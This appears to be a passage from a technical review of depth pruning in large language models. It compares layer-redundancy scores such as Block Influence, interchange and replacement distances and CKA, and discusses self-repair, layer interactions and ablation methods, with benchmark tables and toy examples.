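Models don't always collapse at this depth. When Hinostroza and colleagues used cosine similarity to remove a quarter of the layers from the closely related Llama-3-8B, its corrected retention was still about 70%. This was true whether they scored the layers once or repeatedly, so rescoring doesn't explain the difference. The models, tests and calibration texts all differed, and any of these could have changed which layers were removed.

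BI works better on older or larger models. With ten layers removed from Llama-2-13B, Chen and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 47.5% for ShortGPT and 49.2% for SimDiff. On Mistral-7B with a 20% cut, average retention was 79.8% for ShortGPT and 81.2% for SimDiff. The methods differed more in perplexity, which was 25.7 for ShortGPT and 16.1 for SimDiff, but SimDiff has an advantage on this measure because it sets $\alpha$ using perplexity on the same kind of text.

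SimDiff's best-known result, 91% retention on Llama-2-7B with a quarter of the layers removed, is weaker than it looks. ShortGPT retained 88% in the same comparison. SimDiff's lead comes from WSC, a pronoun test with two choices per question, where it scored 60.6% and ShortGPT scored 36.5%. The intact model scored only 37.5%, well below guessing, so it had no ability on this test for either method to preserve. On the other nine tests, ShortGPT averages 44.0% accuracy and SimDiff 43.0%.

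SimDiff can fail too. With twelve layers removed from Mistral-7B, perplexity reached 1,833 for ShortGPT and 1,131 for SimDiff's MSSD variant, but only 48 for its MASD variant. On Llama-3.1-8B, the MASD variant collapsed when Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9. Adding the size of the update to the score prevents some of BI's failures, but the engineer still has to test the pruned model to know whether the chosen layers were safe to remove.

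## Is a layer redundant in itself, or only for a given test?

An engineer who tests a pruned model has to choose a test, and this choice can change which layers look redundant. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, distinguish two views of the matter. On the structural view, redundancy is a property of the trained model, so one ranking of the layers can serve every use. BI fits this view, because it takes no account of what the pruned model is for. On the functional view, a layer is redundant only relative to an objective and the data used to measure it. For $M$ deletions, the best set of layers to remove is

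$$S^* = \arg\min_{|S|=M} \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D};\, \theta_{-S})$$

where $\theta_{-S}$ is the model without the layers in $S$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the data and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on it. A layer counts as redundant if it belongs to $S^*$, which can change whenever $\mathcal{L}$ or $\mathcal{D}$ does.

A model can be pruned twice, once using perplexity and once using question answering, to compare the two views. If redundancy is structural, both tests should select much the same layers for removal, and the two pruned models should do about equally well on either test. If it is functional, the tests should select different layers, and each pruned model should outperform the other on the test used to prune it. A difference in the layers selected is weak evidence without that difference in performance, since several sets of layers could be equally dispensable.

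### Judging layers by perplexity or by answers

Kim and colleagues removed seven or nine layers from Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, without healing. They judged deletions either by perplexity on C4 or by the answer margin on Commonsense 170k, a collection of training questions from several commonsense benchmarks. The margin measures how much more likely the model is to give the right answer than the wrong ones. They ran seven search algorithms with each measure. The simplest, one-shot selection, tests the deletion of each layer separately in the intact model, then removes the layers whose deletion did the least harm. Others, such as a genetic algorithm, compare whole sets of layers.

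Pruning by perplexity mostly removed consecutive middle-to-late layers, while pruning by answer margin removed layers scattered through the stack. The table shows results for one-shot selection with seven layers removed. Perplexity is measured on WikiText-2, and accuracy is the average over six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score 37.5%.

| Model | Measure | Intact | Layers chosen by perplexity | Layers chosen by answer margin |
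|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | 6.14 | 13.12 | 25.94 |
| | Accuracy | 74.6% | 55.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 6.24 | 14.74 | 110.06 |
| | Accuracy | 75.9% | 59.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Perplexity | 9.71 | 17.53 | 8,623.8 |
| | Accuracy | 74.1% | 58.9% | 55.4% |

The perplexities support the functional view. Llama-3.1-8B can lose seven layers and still predict text tolerably, but not if they are the seven chosen using commonsense questions. The accuracies fit this view less well, because they differ by at most 3.5 points and Qwen3-8B had the lower commonsense accuracy when the layers removed were those chosen using commonsense questions.

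But averages can hide larger differences on individual benchmarks. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing layers to remove by answer margin preserved 66.6% accuracy on WinoGrande, compared with 55.4% when choosing by perplexity, but only 69.0% on PIQA, compared with 75.0%. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) describes the same problem in methods that remove individual weights. Earlier studies had found that the calibration data made little difference, which the paper attributes to averaging over benchmarks.

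The objective had its largest effect on average accuracy, 5.76 points, for Qwen3-8B with nine layers removed by a greedy search. All of that difference comes from BoolQ, where the model scored 85.6% with the removed layers chosen by answer margin and 44.9% with them chosen by perplexity, compared with 86.6% for the intact model. On the other five tests, the model pruned by perplexity did 1.2 points better on average. Qwen3-8B can therefore do without a quarter of its layers on BoolQ if the engineer chooses them by answer margin, but the same deletion lowers its accuracy considerably on other tests.

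Kim and colleagues conclude that the choice of objective and data affects perplexity and which layers are removed much more than the search algorithm does. The same is not true of accuracy, since changing the algorithm moved the average by up to 7.51 points. Longer searches brought modest gains at best. On Llama-3-8B, one-shot selection by answer margin took nine minutes and gave 58.0% accuracy, while a beam search took almost four hours and gave 60.1%.

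Kim and colleagues' claim about which layers are removed is less secure. They measure the overlap between two sets of layers as the number in both divided by the number in either. With perplexity as the test, the seven algorithms had an average overlap of 0.63 on the Llama models but only 0.36 on Qwen3-8B. When removing nine layers from Qwen3-8B, the algorithms chose 22 different layers between them, and no layer was chosen by all seven. Algorithms can therefore disagree about which layers are redundant even when the test is fixed. Kim and colleagues show the layers removed under the two objectives in a diagram but don't report their overlap, so readers can't directly compare the effect of changing the objective with that of changing the algorithm.

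The study also used a single random seed and 64 calibration samples per condition. Each rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy was calculated from seven data points, one per algorithm, and some algorithms had removed the same layers. Models with better perplexity tended to be more accurate when pruned by answer margin (median correlation 0.55) but slightly less accurate when pruned by perplexity (−0.27). Kim and colleagues present these results as general trends, and seven points are too few to support a stronger claim.

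A bigger limitation is that they changed the objective and the data together. Hinostroza and colleagues' pruning experiments on Llama-3-8B help separate the two effects. When they chose which layers to remove by perplexity, the pruned model had 59.0% accuracy on MMLU if they measured perplexity on MMLU's training questions, but only 29.4% if they used web text. Changing only the objective can matter nearly as much. When they used BoolQ's training questions, the pruned model had 62.1% accuracy on the BoolQ test if they chose layers by perplexity and 84.0% if they chose by accuracy.

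### One layer, different tasks

He et al. mapped the cosine score of every layer on several datasets, found that the maps looked much alike, and concluded that some layers matter little whatever the task. Hinostroza et al. also found similar cosine maps across datasets in Mistral and OLMo, but when they mapped the accuracy lost by deleting each layer, the maps differed clearly between datasets. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo cut accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems, but by only about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25% and lowered it on CodeAlpaca by about 6%.

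Accuracy on these two datasets is measured only on the last token of each item, so the gain doesn't show that Mistral became better at solving mathematics problems. Hinostroza and colleagues found that the accuracy scores varied significantly more across datasets, even on a common scale. Some of that variation must be sampling noise, which affects a count of right answers more than an average over thousands of tokens, but noise is unlikely to explain the difference between 41% and 1%.

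A cosine score could not have shown these differences, because it is computed without reference to the right answer. Suppose a layer receives (10, 0, 0) and adds (0, 1, 0) on mathematics texts and (0, 0, 1) on code. Its BI is 0.005 on both. If later layers use the second coordinate to produce the answer and ignore the third, deleting the layer ruins the model's answers on mathematics but doesn't change them on code.

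BI also loses the direction of the update. Adding (0, 1, 0) gives the same BI as adding (0, −1, 0), even if one pushes the model towards the right answer and the other away from it. No value of BI indicates that a layer does harm, so the score can't identify a layer whose removal would help. Similar cosine maps on different texts show that a layer turns the hidden state by similar amounts on each, but not that the layer is equally important for different tasks.

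The cosine ranking also depends on the calibration set in some models. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) found that changing the calibration set barely moved ShortGPT's scores and left the set of removed layers unchanged. Wang and colleagues found the same stability in Llama-3.1-8B, but not in the reasoning models they pruned. In those models, calibrating on competition mathematics tended to make ShortGPT remove shallow layers first, such as layers 1 to 5, while calibrating on books shifted the choice to layers 14 to 23. The islands of high similarity in earlier Qwen models may be the reason, if shallow and deep layers have nearly tied scores that a change of text can reorder, but nobody has tested this explanation.

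How much the calibration data matters also depends on how much of the model is pruned. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026), which estimates each layer's contribution with a small surrogate model, reports that different calibration sets give similar results after mild pruning but clearly different results after heavier pruning. A few layers may be expendable on almost any text, with the choice of further layers to remove depending on the text.

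### How far a choice of layers carries over

If layers were redundant only for one task, the layers chosen for removal using one benchmark would be a poor choice for another. Hinostroza and colleagues tested this by using one benchmark's training questions to choose which layers to prune from Llama-3-8B, then evaluating the pruned model on the other benchmarks. The table shows some of their results with a quarter of the model removed using the accuracy criterion.

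| Questions used to choose the layers | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | BoolQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 81.0% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 65.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 75.0% | 73.6% | 66.9% | 44.8% |
| HellaSwag | 62.5% | 71.5% | 65.8% | 42.8% |
| BoolQ | 67.0% | 68.0% | 84.1% | 35.1% |
| PIQA | 70.2% | 68.5% | 48.6% | 27.8% |
| MMLU | 62.5% | 63.1% | 75.3% | 63.0% |

These results don't fully fit either view. Searching with ARC-Easy's questions produced a better model for HellaSwag than searching with HellaSwag's own, which should not happen if every task had its own set of redundant layers and the search found it. But for MMLU, no other benchmark's questions worked as well as its own. The best of the other seven training sets, OpenBookQA's, preserved 50.5% on MMLU, and PIQA's left the model close to guessing. BoolQ's own questions also worked best for BoolQ, where the best result from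 another benchmark's questions was 78.1%.

MMLU covers far more subjects than the other tests, which may be why their questions are a poor guide to it. For BoolQ, Hinostroza and colleagues suggest instead that the yes-or-no format may be unusually sensitive to pruning. Other results support this. *Prompt-based Depth Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that BoolQ accuracy fell from 62.2% to 38.0% when layer 29 replaced layer 30 in a set of layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B. The paper presents this as a sign that a layer's importance depends on the task. But always answering "yes" scores about 62% on BoolQ and always answering "no" about 38%, so the swap may have changed only the model's default answer. A default answer can't explain the 85.6% that Qwen3-8B kept on BoolQ, which is well above both of those scores.

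*TELL-TALE* (2025), which searches for layers whose removal improves results on a particular task, gives further evidence for both answers. Removing layer 3 from a Llama model improved its results on a harder version of GSM8K, but removing early layers brought accuracy on commonsense tests close to zero. Related tasks tended to depend on similar parts of the network, which is consistent with how ARC-Easy's questions carried over to other tests.

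Some layers are redundant even in a model trained on only one task, so a layer's redundancy on one task doesn't always mean that it is used for others. *TELL-TALE* examines a transformer trained from scratch only to infer linear functions from examples in the prompt. Several of the model's layers were redundant, and a few made its results worse.

### Replacing a layer or swapping two

Redundancy can also mean that two layers do the same job. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, a single-author preprint, compares two ways of testing this. Replacement overwrites the weights of layer $i$ with a copy of those of layer $j$, so that $j$'s computation runs twice and $i$'s disappears. Interchange exchanges their weights, so both computations still run once but in the opposite order. Garcia measures how far the next-token probabilities move from the intact model's, using KL divergence, the quantity that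 distillation minimises:

$$d_{\text{repl}} = \max\big(\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftarrow j}),\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{j\leftarrow i})\big)$$

$$d_{\text{inter}} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftrightarrow j})$$

Here $p$ denotes the intact model's probabilities, the arrows show what was done to the weights, and the averages are over a set of prompts. Replacement can go in either direction, and the formula uses the worse of the two.

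The interchange and replacement tests can give different results. Suppose one layer always adds (0, 5, 0) to the hidden state and the next always adds (0, 0, 5). Their order makes no difference, so the interchange distance is 0. But if one layer replaces the other, together they add (0, 0, 10) or (0, 10, 0) instead of (0, 5, 5), which could change the output a lot. Interchange tests whether the layers work independently of each other, while replacement tests whether they compute the same thing.

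Neither test directly measures whether a layer can be removed. In the example, deleting either layer loses its whole contribution, even though the interchange distance is 0. Two identical layers that both add (0, 5, 0) pass both tests, but deleting one still halves their combined update. Garcia acknowledges that a low interchange distance doesn't guarantee safe removal, and the support for using it comes from experiments.

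In those experiments, Garcia used the distances to choose which layers to delete. The table shows the resulting rise in perplexity on about 5,000 words of WikiText-2 for this method and for choosing layers by BI, by CKA (a measure of feature similarity) or at random.

| Layers chosen by | Qwen3-8B, 1 removed | Qwen3-8B, 3 removed | Llama-3.1-8B, 1 removed | Llama-3.1-8B, 3 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
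| Interchange | 2.5% | 10.2% | 9.2% | 40.3% |
| Replacement | 11.2% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 39.1% |
| BI | 2.5% | 20.3% | 24.1% | 489.5% |
| CKA | 9.6% | 24.3% | – | – |
| Random choice | 6.6% | 17.2% | 20.2% | 40.4% |

On Qwen3-8B, the two tests chose different layers, and removing those chosen by replacement raised perplexity over four times as much as removing those chosen by interchange. On Llama-3.1-8B, the tests again disagreed about which layers were redundant. Interchange chose layers 24 to 26 and replacement chose layers 9 to 11, but removing either set raised perplexity by practically the same amount. A random choice of three layers did just as well.

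Garcia attributes the difference between the models to their replacement distances. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers had a replacement distance below 0.05. In Qwen3-8B, the lowest distance among 102 pairs was 0.171, so hardly any layer could replace another.

The size of the gap on Qwen3-8B depends partly on how each method turns pair distances into a list of layers to delete. The 10.2% comes from a version of interchange that takes its layers from one region of the stack. A version that spreads them out degraded the model by 15.3%. Layers 15 and 17 had the lowest replacement distance of any pair, yet the replacement method deleted layer 32 first. That degraded the model by 11.2%, whereas deleting layer 17 would have degraded it by 2.5%. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, replacement distances predicted the damage from single deletions better than interchange distances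 did, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.57.

Garcia's BI results for Llama-3.1-8B should also be read with caution. Garcia used BI to remove layers 2, 3 and 5, whereas other studies usually find the lowest scores much deeper in Llama models. Perplexity rose nearly sixfold after these three layers were removed, but only about fourfold when Gahtan and colleagues used BI to remove six layers from the same model. The scores or the text used to compute them therefore probably differed.

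### Feature similarity as a selector

CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares the hidden states of many tokens at two depths. In its common linear form, with one token per row in $X$ and $Y$ and the average row subtracted from each, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

CKA equals 1 when the distances between tokens at one depth are proportional to those at the other. Applying the same rotation to all the hidden states doesn't change it. BI would detect a layer that rotated every hidden state by 90 degrees, but the CKA between that layer's input and output could still be 1, even though later layers depend on particular information being in particular directions.

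On Qwen3-8B, CKA selected layer 7, and deleting it raised perplexity by 9.6%. Interchange and BI both selected layer 17, and deleting that raised perplexity by 2.5%. CKA's choice was also worse than a randomly chosen layer, layer 10, whose deletion raised perplexity by 6.6%. This comparison covers one deletion in one model, but CKA also did worse than random choice when three layers were deleted.

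Replacement and interchange distances have the advantage of measuring the model's output, but they don't compare it with the right answer, so a swap that corrected the model's mistakes would count as damage, just like one that introduced mistakes. They also can't show which tasks will suffer. After the single deletion chosen by interchange distance, Qwen3-8B kept 96.0% of its accuracy on ARC-Easy and 95.7% on HellaSwag, but only 74.9% on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the exact last word of a passage. Correcting the two multiple-choice results for guessing would lower them by only about two points.

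## Does a small change to the residual stream mean the layer is not causally needed?

When researchers conclude from a low similarity score that a model doesn't need a layer, they rely on four steps:

1. The layer barely turns the hidden state, so its update is small.
2. The update is small, so the later layers compute nearly the same updates without it.
3. The later layers compute nearly the same updates, so the output hardly changes.
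4. The output hardly changes after deletion, so the intact model wasn't using the layer.

Each of these steps can fail. A small angle doesn't guarantee a small update, because an update that points along or against the hidden state changes only the state's length. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that updates in Llama 3.1 70B tended to point against the residual stream in much of the first half of the network and along it after the middle.

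They also found that neighbouring hidden states often had cosine similarities close to 1, and attributed this to a known tendency of transformer hidden states to cluster around a common direction. Such clustering can hide a large change. Suppose every hidden state contains the same vector (100, 0, 0), and a layer turns (100, 3, 0) into (100, 0, 3). The layer has replaced everything that distinguishes this hidden state from others, but its BI is only 0.0009.

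### Direction and amplification

Even an update that really is small can have a large effect on the output. Let $G$ be the function that the rest of the model computes after layer $\ell$, from the hidden state to the logits, which are the scores that softmax turns into next-token probabilities. With the layer in place, the model outputs $G(x+f)$, where $x$ is the hidden state entering the layer and $f$ is the layer's update. Without the layer, it outputs $G(x)$. For a short update, the difference is approximately

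$$G(x+f) - G(x) \approx J f$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of $G$ at $x$, the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every entry of the hidden state. If $g_v$ is the row of $J$ for token $v$, that token's logit changes by about

$$g_v \cdot f = \|g_v\|\,\|f\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the update and the direction in which the logit rises fastest. BI depends on the length of $f$ relative to $x$ and on the angle between the two. It carries no information about $\|g_v\|$ or $\theta$, which depend on the later layers.

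If we ignore the paths through attention to other tokens, $J$ is a product with one factor for each later layer:

$$J = U\,(I+J_{L-1})\cdots(I+J_{\ell+1})$$

$J_k$ is the derivative of layer $k$'s update with respect to its input, and $U$ is the derivative of the final step from hidden state to logits. A component of the update grows to 6.7 times its original length if each of 20 later layers enlarges it by 10%, and shrinks to 12% of that length if each layer shrinks it by 10%. In the theorem of Hinostroza and colleagues, such amplification makes a layer with an arbitrarily low score essential.

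Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured how layers of Llama 3.1 8B respond to the previous layer's update by computing the eigenvalues of $(J_k + J_k^\top)/2$. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the layer multiplies a change in its input by roughly $1+\lambda$, so it cancels the change when $\lambda = -1$ and enlarges it by half when $\lambda = 0.5$.

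The analysis covered the 50 directions that contributed most to the preceding layer's update. In 50 cases where the two layers' updates pointed in partly opposite directions, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5. In 50 other cases they clustered around 0, which leaves the preceding layer's update unchanged. Updates of the same length can therefore have very different effects, depending on their direction. However, the 50 directions account for only a little over 15% of the preceding update's variance, so the analysis leaves out most of it.

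In five of the seven model families that Patrawala and colleagues studied, neighbouring layers partly reversed each other's updates, which had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this effect. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, while engineers mostly prune deeper ones.

Deep layers may amplify updates less, since Sun and colleagues found derivatives close to the identity there in Llama-2-7B. If every factor $I+J_k$ is close to $I$, then $Jf$ is roughly $Uf$, the update's direct contribution to the logits. This is a good reason to expect similarity scores to work better in deep layers than in shallow ones. But a small direct contribution can still matter when two tokens have nearly equal logits and the update determines which one ranks first.

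### How far the effect of a skipped layer reaches

Csordás and colleagues tested directly how much later layers depend on earlier ones. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K examples, once intact and once with layer $s$ skipped, and compared the updates of every later layer $l$:

$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state in the intact run and $\bar h$ is the hidden state in the altered run. A value of 1 means the later layer's update changed by as much as its own length. The measure takes the maximum over tokens and examples because a layer may matter only rarely. BI averages over tokens, so it would tend to miss such a layer.

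Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed the updates made by later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. These results are shown as heat maps on a scale from 0 to 1, with no averages. But measured by the change in output probabilities, the late layers were about as important as the early ones. So a layer can have little effect on later layers and still affect the output considerably, because its update also reaches the logits directly.

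A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen token and measured the effect only on later tokens. Layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later computation, except for a few at the very top. Their effect on later predictions was also much smaller than that of layers in the first half.

To see what the second half does instead, they used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate hidden state into next-token probabilities as if it were the final one. From about the middle of the model, these predictions rapidly approached the model's final predictions. They concluded that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token.

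Removing the late layers could still do harm in a generative task. The experiment used fixed text, so a worse prediction at one token couldn't change the tokens that followed. When a model writes its own answer, late layers can affect future tokens by changing the text that precedes them, even if they have little effect through attention.

The experiments also bear on whether harder reasoning needs deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues summarised how deep the influential layers lie with a depth score:

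$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

where $e_l$ is layer $l$'s effect on later tokens. If harder problems used deeper layers, $d$ should rise with difficulty. It didn't, either across the difficulty levels of MATH or with the number of facts that questions in the MQuAKE dataset require the model to combine. They used only 20 examples per level, and the score leaves out a layer's effect on the current token, which is where late layers matter most.

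Not every model follows the same pattern. In Qwen3-32B, early layers hardly built on each other's results from earlier tokens. The model seemed to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40 of 64, and at that point all the earlier computation appeared to matter. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) also found that in protein models, which work on amino acids instead of words, skipping later layers often had only a minor effect on the remaining computation. Protein models that don't predict tokens one after another had a second region of weak effects among the early layers.

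Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original top predictions, so even at the high end the top prediction changed for about five tokens in every 100. Interfering with the first layer, however, was catastrophic. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that the first layer was the only one whose deletion noticeably raised perplexity.

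Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four overlapping stages:

- The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
- The next layers build up features of the text, with little progress towards a prediction.
- From about the middle, many components together turn these features into a prediction.
- The last layers sharpen the prediction by suppressing features that no longer help.

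They compare the third stage to a vote among many small networks, in which a layer can take part without being necessary for the outcome. This would explain why removing one layer there seldom changes the result. They call their evidence for the stages tentative.

In 15 of the 16 models that Gahtan and colleagues measured, effective depth was lower than $2L/(L+1)$, the value for unrelated updates, mostly by 20% to 44%. They attribute most of this gap to correlations between the layers' updates, not to unused layers. But correlated updates make it more plausible that one layer can partly replace another.

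### When other layers compensate

A model may use a layer that it can do without, because other layers can take over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They compared two measures of an attention sublayer's importance for the token that the model considers most likely:

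- The direct effect is what the sublayer's own update adds to the token's logit, with all other updates held fixed.
- The total effect is the change in the logit when they replace the update and let all later layers respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the replacement may also disrupt later layers, which would increase the total effect. Later layers changed in ways that compensated for the replacement, which researchers call self-repair. This compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

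McGrath and colleagues identified two sources of self-repair. Sometimes a later attention sublayer contributed more, as sublayer 20 did when they replaced the output of attention sublayer 18. In other cases, later MLPs that normally lower the token's logit lowered it less. At layer 23, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the later layers' response. The compensation was incomplete on average, so replacing a sublayer still did some damage, but much less than its direct effect would suggest.

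Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single attention heads too, on ordinary text and in several model families. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it costs only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit even rose after the removal.

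Part of the repair requires no response from any later head or MLP. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final hidden state by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the hidden state, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$, which enlarges everything that is left. For a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP sublayers run in parallel, the change is

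$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most.

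Some of the repair is a by-product of normalisation, so they doubt that models learn self-repair as a separate skill. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, doesn't explain the repair either, because Chinchilla was trained without it. Several heads may also be able to do the same job, with the first one to do it signalling that it is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. But this can't be true of every head, because some induction heads, which copy earlier text, don't seem to be repaired.

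Patrawala and colleagues also observed compensation between neighbouring layers. They scaled one layer's update up or down in the input to the next layer. The next layer's own update opposed the scaled one more strongly when it was doubled and less strongly when it was reduced. When they removed the update completely, the next layer sometimes added a vector pointing in the same direction as the missing one, especially early in the stack. They note that this may be a separate effect, since such inputs never occur in normal use.

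### Deleting two layers at once

Compensation makes the damage from a set of deletions hard to predict from single deletions. Kim and colleagues write the damage from deleting a set of layers $S$ as

$$\Delta(S) = \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D};\,\theta_{-S}) - \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D};\,\theta)$$

which is the loss without those layers minus the loss of the intact model. In general, $\Delta(S_1 \cup S_2)$ differs from $\Delta(S_1)+\Delta(S_2)$, because deleting one layer changes the input to the layers after it.

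A toy model chooses between two answers, and the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's by four times the second coordinate of the hidden state. The hidden state starts as (10, 0). Layer A adds (0, 1), and then layer B adds (0, 1) only if the second coordinate is still 0. With both layers in place, B adds nothing and the right answer gets a probability of 98.2%. Deleting either layer alone doesn't change this probability, because the other layer still sets the second coordinate to 1. Deleting both lowers it to 50%. A's BI is 0.005 and B's is exactly 0, so both are excellent candidates for deletion by ShortGPT's criterion.

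Deleting one layer can also do more harm than deleting two. Suppose the hidden state starts as (10, 1), which already favours the right answer. Layer C adds (0, −2), which favours the wrong one, and layer D adds (0, 2) only if the second coordinate is negative. Deleting D alone ruins the answer because it leaves C's error in place, but deleting both layers does no harm. The table gives $\Delta$, the increase in cross-entropy loss.

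| Layers deleted | A and B (backup) | C and D (correction) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0 | 4.00 |
| Both | 0.675 | 0 |

Someone who tested only single deletions would therefore wrongly conclude that A and B can be removed together and that C and D cannot. In trained models, self-repair resembles the case of A and B, and the reversals that Patrawala and colleagues found resemble the case of C and D. Those reversals give some reason to consider deleting neighbouring layers together, though nobody seems to have tested whether pairs that cancel strongly are safer to remove.

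Neighbouring layers can also be a poor choice to skip. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) skipped eight layers of LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. The model kept 94% of its GSM8K score when the selection method avoided consecutive layers, but only 40% when the method allowed them. On HumanEval, it kept 60% and 8% respectively. The two versions skipped different layers, so adjacency may not fully explain the difference.

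Interactions between layers don't always matter much. One-shot selection ignores them, yet when Kim and colleagues used it to remove seven layers from Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity on C4 was 16.72, compared with 16.58 for a beam search. The gap was larger on Qwen3-8B, at 22.20 against 19.92 with seven layers removed and 29.51 against 23.97 with nine.

### When deletion harms, but the layer doesn't hold the ability

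Conversely, a layer does not necessarily contain the ability a model loses without it. The first layer is the clearest example. Deleting it ruins nearly everything a model can do, but nobody concludes that it stores all the model's knowledge. Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the token embedding, so the later layers receive unfamiliar input when it is removed.

The same could be true, to a lesser degree, of any layer. Gromov and colleagues' success with brief healing suggests that part of the damage from pruning occurs because later layers receive input they weren't trained on. A drop on GSM8K after a layer is deleted may mean that the layer did arithmetic, or that arithmetic is done by a later layer whose input has changed.

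Comparing direct and total effects only partly answers this question. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so the damage from replacing their output must come through later layers. But the comparison can't show whether those later layers are missing information they need or are disrupted by an unusual vector.

Changing the replacement can narrow this down. Researchers use the word ablation for any intervention that removes a component's normal output, and they can put different things in its place:

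| What replaces the layer's update | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as in skipping or pruning | Can the model work without the layer? | Also removes any constant part of the update and can change the stream's length considerably |
| The average update over many inputs | Does the behaviour depend on how the update varies between inputs? | The average may be a vector that the layer never produces |
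| The update from another input | Does the behaviour depend on the update for this particular input? | Can add misleading information, and results vary with the input chosen |

Suppose a layer always adds 5 to the second of three coordinates, and adds 1 or −1 to the third depending on whether the answer is yes or no. Skipping the layer removes both. If half the answers are yes, replacing the update with its average, (0, 5, 0), removes only the information about the answer. Replacing it with an update from another input keeps the 5 but gives the third coordinate the wrong sign half the time. If accuracy drops sharply when the layer is skipped but holds up with the average, it depends on the constant 5 and not on the information about the answer. An engineer could then replace the layer with a fixed vector and lose almost no accuracy.

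The methods also differ in how much they trigger self-repair through normalisation. Rushing and Nanda studied one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. The final scaling factor shrank on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on another input, on 98.75% when they replaced it with the average output, and on all of them when they set it to zero. They recommend holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation when studying what a component does. Skipping the layer is still the right test for pruning, because the pruned model will run without the layer and benefit from any repair.

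Csordás and colleagues replaced a token's entire hidden state at a given depth, rather than one layer's update, with an average hidden state to test how deep into the model the information at that token is still needed. For an arithmetic prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, every token mattered until about the middle of the model, and replacing its hidden state after that had little effect. By then, the information needed for the answer had presumably moved to other positions. The deeper layers may still be needed to process that information at the position where the model writes its answer.

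Rushing and Nanda point out that ablation can produce combinations of internal values that no real input would cause, and a model's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works. No replacement for the ablated values avoids this problem entirely.

### The score as a first filter

These objections are much weaker if an engineer uses the score only to decide which layers to test. There are about 3.4 million ways to remove seven of 32 layers. A search that removes one layer at a time, testing every remaining candidate at each step, needs 203 tests. If the engineer first uses BI to narrow the choice to 12 layers, the same search needs 63.

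The score can then be wrong quite often without much harm. If the shortlist includes an essential layer, the deletion test should reveal the mistake after one wasted run. Leaving out a dispensable layer means the engineer misses a chance to remove it, but this doesn't damage the model. The shortlist only has to contain seven layers that the model can lose together, and their order doesn't matter.

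In the expansion $Jf$, the change in the logits can't exceed the length of $f$ times the largest factor by which $J$ stretches any vector. If two layers' updates are equally well aligned with the directions that matter, removing the layer with the shorter update should usually do less damage. The weak correlations that Hinostroza and colleagues found in the middle layers show that update length is only a rough guide, but using it can still avoid many tests.

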